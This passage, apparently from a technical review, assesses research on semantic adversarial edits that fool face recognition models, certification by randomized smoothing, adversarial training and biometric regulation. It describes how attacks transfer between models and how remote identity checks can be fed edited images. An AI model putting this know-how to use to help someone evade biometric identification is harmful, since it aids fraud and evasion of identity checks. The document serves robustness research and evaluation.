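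At large budgets, PGD seems to have the opposite weakness. Given eight times the original budget, it failed to fool the CASIA-WebFace model on 12.6% of faces, although FAB fooled that model on every face, with edits averaging 2.68 in size. If PGD missed no edits within that budget, an eighth of the faces must need edits larger than 8, and the rest must average less than 2. That is possible but not very plausible, given that FAB found only ten edits of size 1 or less. More likely, PGD's ten steps were too few to search such a large region. The two attacks rank the models in the same order at the original budget, which gives that ranking some extra support.

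They rank the attributes differently. In FAB's ranking, gender comes first for ArcFace and the CASIA-WebFace model, and third for the VGGFace2 model, behind eyeglasses and pose. Age is fourth and smile last for all three. Pérez and colleagues say the difference arises because FAB can change whose face is shown. They find it reasonable that models tell people apart partly by gender, since people probably do too. They attribute the high rank of pose instead to the flawed pictures that StyleGAN produces when a head turns too far.

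This account only partly fits the gender ranking. If the boundary between two people were flat, the attribute with the largest share of the smallest combined edit would also need the smallest change when edited alone. For ArcFace, gender has the largest share but needs the largest change, 28.9 times its budget compared with 3.4 for pose. So either the boundary is strongly curved or FAB's edits are far from the smallest ones. The voting formula could make this worse because it gives extra weight to large edits, where FAB's search probably performed worst. Pérez and colleagues decided that the single-attribute FAB results were not a reliable basis for analysis. The same doubt should extend to FAB's combined ranking, so PGD's ranking is the safer one to use.

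### What the certificates show

PGD gives an upper limit on robustness, and the certificates were meant to give a lower one. Pérez and colleagues computed certificates for 500 faces, and a table in their 2023 version lists the average certified radius for each model. The table also gives each average in the study's own measure of total edit size, where 1 is the edge of the identity-preserving region, so that the two kinds of noise can be compared.

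| | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, average radius | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Equal noise, edit size covered in every direction | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Shaped noise, average proxy radius | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Shaped noise, edit size covered in every direction | 1.22 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Shaped noise did better for the edits that the study focuses on, even though it gave smaller averages. Pérez and colleagues point out the smaller averages and suggest that they may have chosen the noise's shape badly, but the proxy radius of Eiras and colleagues compares only volumes. ArcFace's average ball falls short of the 0.8 needed to contain the whole identity-preserving region, while its average ellipsoid, which has less volume but the right shape, extends 22% beyond that region.

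The charts in the 2023 version mark an identity-preserving region along the radius axis, and Pérez and colleagues describe the certified accuracy within it as "remarkably low". The text gives neither the accuracy as a percentage nor the radius of the mark. The mark would most naturally fall at the region's proxy radius, which is 0.46 for shaped noise and 0.8 for equal noise.

The average ellipsoid covers the region even though few faces have a certificate that large. This can happen because easy inputs dominate the average, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. At a noise level of 1, raising a model's success rate on noisy copies of an input from 99% to 99.9% increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average as raising the success rate on another input from 0 to 76%. Sun, Mao and colleagues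 warn that a face recognition model could have a high average and still consistently fail on some difficult faces. In the 2022 study, the share of faces certified for the entire region would have been more useful to report than the average. The study's curves also take the best result over five levels of equal noise and six of shaped noise, so no single smoothed model necessarily achieves every result shown.

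Low certified accuracy does not establish the conclusion Pérez and colleagues draw from it, that "these models can be fooled by stronger attacks" and are extremely vulnerable to simple semantic edits. Cohen and colleagues classify certification methods as exact or conservative, and note that a conservative method may fail to certify an input even when no harmful change exists. Randomized smoothing is conservative, so a missing certificate can mean either that an error is nearby or that the errors are farther away, where they are harmless.

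There is a particular reason to expect errors farther out here. When the noise in each attribute equals its budget, about 96% of the random variants fall outside the identity-preserving region, because five moderate changes together usually exceed the total budget. (The sum of five squared standard normal variables is below 1 only 3.7% of the time.) Many of those variants may well show a different person. If the model then gives a different answer, that answer is correct but still lowers the certificate.

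The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a low certified accuracy also does not mean that the original ArcFace or FaceNet has a low robust accuracy. The study therefore gives a good upper limit on the robustness of the three original models but no lower limit. The evidence that someone can fool these models comes from the edits that PGD found, and the certificates add little.

### The limits that the authors admit

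Pérez and colleagues could test face recognition models only on faces generated by StyleGAN, and they list three weaknesses of this approach. The pictures may contain artefacts, the generator's training data is presumably biased and so limits the variety of faces, and the attribute directions remain partly entangled. The bias makes it risky to apply the study's percentages to any real population, whose mix of faces may be quite different.

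Artefacts are a more direct problem because they can cause errors unrelated to the attribute. Pérez and colleagues looked at a random selection of the edits that fooled ArcFace and judged that most preserved the person's identity. Some did not, typically because the original picture already had artefacts or the face was a child's. They also traced some failures under pose edits to visible flaws in the generated picture. They did not count these cases, so it is unclear how many of the 753 to discard.

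The FAB results led Pérez and colleagues to question the budget, because some faces with large edits still looked very much like the original, while others with small edits shared few features with it. They concluded that distance in StyleGAN's latent space may be a poor measure of how much a person's identity has changed. The whole method depends on that distance to determine which edits count as errors.

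The difficulty is clearest with children's faces. Moving a child's face along the age direction quickly alters several other features, while the same movement changes few features of an adult's face. A limit that is reasonable for a 40-year-old man can therefore allow changes that make a child look like a different person.

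## What the results imply for deployed biometric systems, in the light of later tests (2023–2026)

Pérez and colleagues counted a failure whenever a stranger's gallery image was closer to the edited face than the person's own. ArcFace's robust accuracy of 84.9% on this test does not mean that an airport gate using ArcFace would get edited faces wrong about 15% of the time. Operators describe a verification system by two error rates. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it rejects. Both depend on a threshold, and the study used none.

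Suppose a gate checks whether a traveller is Alice by comparing her picture with her stored image, and accepts distances below 1.0. If an edited picture of Alice is 0.7 away from her stored image and 0.6 away from Becky's, the study counts a failure, but the gate lets her through. If the distances are 1.2 and 1.3, the study counts a success, but the gate turns her away. The 15% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of false rejections. It does not estimate false matches either, because the attack succeeds if the edited picture is closer to any other person's image than to Alice's. To pass the gate as Becky, Alice would need an edit that matches Becky in particular.

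Identification is closer to what the study measured, but an identification system can also use a threshold and return no match. A threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000 would let through about ten strangers per search in a gallery of 100,000, so a large gallery needs a much stricter threshold. This makes an edited face more likely to match no one, which the study's nearest-match rule does not allow.

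The attack in the study starts from the gallery image itself, which makes the model's task easier. A passport photograph may be nine years old, so the traveller's embedding is already some way from the stored one before any editing. On the other hand, the attacker in the study had full access to the model, which few real attackers have.

### A test on real photographs

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, removed several of these differences. They took 372 pairs of real photographs, 216 from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 156 from VGG-Face, an older collection than VGGFace2. Each pair shows the same person twice. For one photograph in each pair, they found a latent code from which StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, could reproduce it almost exactly. Their attack, BoundStyle, then shifts the code to make the edited face as dissimilar as possible to the other photograph.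 The face recognition model fails if the similarity drops below a threshold, set so that the model accepts 1% of strangers on unedited images.

BoundStyle resembles the PGD attack of 2022, with 30 steps and a limit, $\beta$, on the length of the shift, but it can move the code in any direction, not only along five named attributes. ArcFace's accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 99.5% without edits to 94.4% at the smallest $\beta$ and 45.0% at the largest. The other six models did about as badly, scoring between 39.5% and 52.6% at the largest $\beta$. The ArcFace model used a small network designed for phones, so it is probably not the one that Pérez and colleagues tested.

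The attack works without full access to the target model. When Shapira and colleagues made the edits against one model and tried them on another, the attack kept on average 76% of its success rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 86% on VGG-Face. Three of the seven models share the same basic network, which probably helped, and a commercial system may differ more. Even so, an operator can't rely on keeping the model secret for protection.

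They also looked at what the successful edits had in common. In the largest-budget edits against one model, the five main directions of change corresponded to an older face, different lighting and nose shape, a younger face, a turned head, and a different facial width. Age and pose were prominent in 2022 too, but eyeglasses, the top attribute then, are not on this list. The later analysis finds where the edits vary most, not which part of an edit causes the error, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, glasses may have ranked first in 2022 partly because the attack could change only five attributes.

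An attack that looks semantic can also rely partly on invisible pixel changes. Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, an attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, and found that simple noise-removing filters such as JPEG compression restored much of the models' accuracy against DiffPrivate. Compression hardly affects someone's apparent age, so part of DiffPrivate's success must come from these pixel changes. The same filters raised accuracy against BoundStyle by at most six percentage points.

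### Whether people still see the same person

Pérez and colleagues judged by eye whether an edit preserved identity. They also said that people might make the same mistakes as the models, and that it is hard to define when a model should change its answer. Shapira and colleagues showed 181 volunteers 30 pairs of photographs each and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers next to ArcFace's results.

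| Edit budget $\beta$ | People | ArcFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild | ArcFace, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | about 85 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| 1 | 64.8 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
| 1.5 | 57.3 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 74.1 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 33.2 | 45.0 | 34.4 |

ArcFace recognised the edited faces more often than people did at every budget. At the largest budget, people said the photographs showed different people in two thirds of their answers, so it is odd to count the same answer from the model as an error. Shapira and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test, not a realistic scenario. But even the smallest budget lowered people's recognition rate by about 20 percentage points, more than it lowered ArcFace's on either dataset.

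This does not make the models' failures harmless. ArcFace has an advantage in the comparison, because its threshold is lenient and people are poor at matching strangers' faces. The faces that fooled ArcFace may also differ from those that fooled people. To separate the two, researchers would have to check whether most people still accept each edited photograph that a model rejects. An attack would then count as a success only if they did, as in the 2018 experiment by Song and colleagues.

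An edit that prevents a match can also be harmless in verification but serious in identification. If someone applies for a bank account online with a doctored photograph that no longer looks like them, the bank should reject it, even though the photograph was originally of them. But if the police are searching for that person, or a passport office is checking whether they already have a passport under another name, the failure to match is what the attacker wanted.

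The volunteers' answers cannot show whether the 2022 edits preserved identity, because there is no conversion between the two studies' measures of edit size. A $\beta$ of 1 is a distance in any direction in the latent space of StyleGAN3, while a total size of 1 in the 2022 study is a weighted combination of five attributes in an older generator. Pérez and colleagues could have run the same kind of test on their 753 successful edits against ArcFace, and the 84.9% will remain hard to interpret until someone does.

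### Edits made without an attack

People also edit photographs without meaning to fool anyone. In *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*, Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024) measured how such edits affect ArcFace and a newer model, AdaFace. They tested edits to 26 attributes, such as black hair, eyeglasses and anger, using photographs of 300 people from three collections. In most tests, they adapted a diffusion model to ten photographs of a person, then used a text prompt to generate a new picture of that person, for instance with black hair. This procedure does not search for pictures that the face recognition model gets wrong.

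They reported the false non-match rate at two thresholds. With ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the request for black hair raised the rate from 10% to 87% at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000, but only from 1% to 6% at a threshold that accepts one in 1,000. Both results come from the same pictures, so saying that black hair "breaks" ArcFace means little without the threshold. AdaFace's rate rose from 5% to 16% at the stricter threshold. That threshold is an uncertain estimate, because it depends on the few most similar pairs of strangers among only 100 people from this collection.

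Much of the increase in errors came from the image generator. When Banerjee and colleagues asked it to redraw people without changing anything, ArcFace's false non-match rate at the stricter threshold rose from 10% to 24%. In the gender test, the rate was 83% when the request was for a man and 59% when it was for a woman. Each person presumably received both requests, one of which matched their own gender and so asked for no change. The two rates add up to 142%, and the rate for the requests that didn't match can't exceed 100%, so ArcFace must have rejected at least 42% of comparisons when the request matched.

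The 2022 study has the same problem, because its attribute directions are entangled. Banerjee and colleagues dealt with it by modifying the editing method so that it stays closer to the original person, and the black-hair rate fell from 87% to 19%. Some of that improvement may be illusory. When they used another AI model to check pictures from a different collection, it found black hair in only 41% of those for which they had requested it, and a picture that has not changed is easy to recognise. (The checking model was itself unreliable. On photographs with known attributes, it was right 59.3% of the time.)

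Smiling again had little effect. Requesting a happy face raised ArcFace's rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 10% to 16%, a smaller increase than redrawing the face without any edit caused. Requesting glasses raised the rate on that dataset to 42%, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the rate was 30% with glasses and 33% without any edit. Glasses barely changed AdaFace's rate on either dataset. These results suggest that glasses are a smaller problem in ordinary use than the 2022 ranking implies. They do not contradict that ranking, because an average request for glasses is a much milder test than a search for the worst pair.

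### Training against semantic edits

The usual defence against pixel attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. This takes a lot of computation because every round of training needs new attacks. Shapira and colleagues made it practical for semantic edits by cutting BoundStyle from 30 steps to three. Preparing the photographs still took about nine days of computing time on a single graphics card, and training one model then took four days on eight cards.

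The StyleAT method raised the accuracy of a ResNet model on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 39.5% to 50.7% at the largest budget, without lowering its accuracy on unedited photographs. On VGG-Face, the same model's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.3%, or one more correct pair out of 156. The gains at the smallest budget may matter more, because people still recognised most of the edited faces. Accuracy there rose from 93.5% to 97.7% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and from 84.0% to 88.5% on VGG-Face, although the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets.

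StyleAT trains the model on edits up to the largest budget, including many that would make most people think the face was somebody else's. In effect, this teaches the model to accept less similar faces as the same person, which could make it easier for an attacker to pass for a chosen victim. Shapira and colleagues tested only attacks that make a person unrecognisable, so their results do not rule this out. Another drawback, which they point out, is that a model trained with StyleAT still recognises people who use edits like these to keep face recognition software from identifying them in photographs online.

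The defence has no guarantees, and Shapira and colleagues suggest randomized smoothing in the latent space as future work. Pérez and colleagues had already tried this in 2022, for five directions, but the new paper does not cite them. Speed is one obstacle. BoundStyle takes roughly six to eight seconds for its 30 steps, and a certificate like those from 2022 needs about 10,000 generated variants of each face. At the same speed, one certificate would take over half an hour. Generating variants in batches would shorten this, but certification would still be slow for a queue at a border.

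### Guarantees for verification

Another drawback of the 2022 certificates for real systems is that they treat the gallery as a fixed list of possible answers. When someone new enrols, the probabilities change and the operator must recompute the certificates. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) develops a guarantee for verification, which has no such list and requires the model to handle people it never saw in training.

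They require the network to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves farther than its input. If an attacker changes the pixels by a total distance of $\|\delta\|$, the embedding $z$ moves by at most $\|\delta\|$. The system compares embeddings by the angle between them, and simple geometry shows how far the angle can change. If the angle to the stored embedding is $\theta$ and the system accepts angles up to $\tau$, it will still accept the face as long as

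$$\|\delta\| < \|z\|\,\sin(\tau - \theta),$$

provided that the gap $\tau - \theta$ is positive and less than 90 degrees. With a gap of 10 degrees and an embedding of length 1, the attacker would need a change of at least 0.17. An embedding twice as long doubles the guarantee, in line with the finding by Paik and colleagues that the certified radius is proportional to this length. They also found that applying a certifiable training method to typical face recognition systems gives very small radii, and proposed a different one that gives larger radii.

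The guarantee of Paik and colleagues applies to the decision that a gate makes. It needs no random sampling and does not change when other people enrol. But like other pixel certificates, it is unlikely to cover the edits in the 2022 study, such as glasses or a turned head. The 2022 certificates cover those edits, but they do not apply to the gate's decision.

Even a certificate that covered both would not make a system secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much. In face recognition, a certificate guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same for images close to the submitted one, but not that the answer is right. If Alice submits a picture that the system already matches to Becky, the certificate may guarantee that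 slightly different versions of it match Becky too.

### What operators can do

Pérez and colleagues suggested either storing images of each person with and without glasses or asking people to take their glasses off, though they considered both inconvenient. Versions of both are already in use. The United States has required people to remove their glasses for passport photographs since 2016, with rare medical exceptions. Apple's Face ID lets users register a second appearance, and those who want to use it with a mask can add scans of themselves wearing their glasses.

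Storing a second image of everyone doubles the gallery for identification, which would lower accuracy by about two percentage points at the rate of decline in the 2022 study. Changes to glasses alone caused more errors than that in all three models, so the second image would probably be worth storing, at least for the FaceNets. Asking people to remove their glasses doesn't lower accuracy, but it only works when they cooperate, as at a gate, and not when a camera is searching a crowd.

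Neither measure would stop a deliberate attacker, who can change age or pose instead. But an attacker who edits an image digitally also has to get it into the system, which is hard at a staffed gate. Remote identity checks are more exposed, since the applicant can upload an edited photograph or use software that replaces the camera's images with false ones. Shapira and colleagues studied only such digital attacks and did not test whether the edits work in front of a camera.

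In the digital identity guidelines it revised in 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells providers of remote identity checks to guard against injected and manipulated images. The guidelines also allow a false-match rate of at most one in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the rate used in the StyleAT tests and the same as the lower rate used in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues. The StyleAT accuracies would therefore probably be lower in a system that follows the guidelines.

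Software that detects edited images can help, but it does not replace a robust model. Shapira and colleagues note that detectors often miss images from generators they were not trained on, and that rejecting every edited picture would also turn away people who had only used a beauty filter.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against "adversarial examples". It sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not specify which edits a system must withstand. The Act originally applied these duties to biometric systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. They cover remote identification, such as searching a crowd for a suspect, but the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes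 those that only verify that people are who they claim to be.
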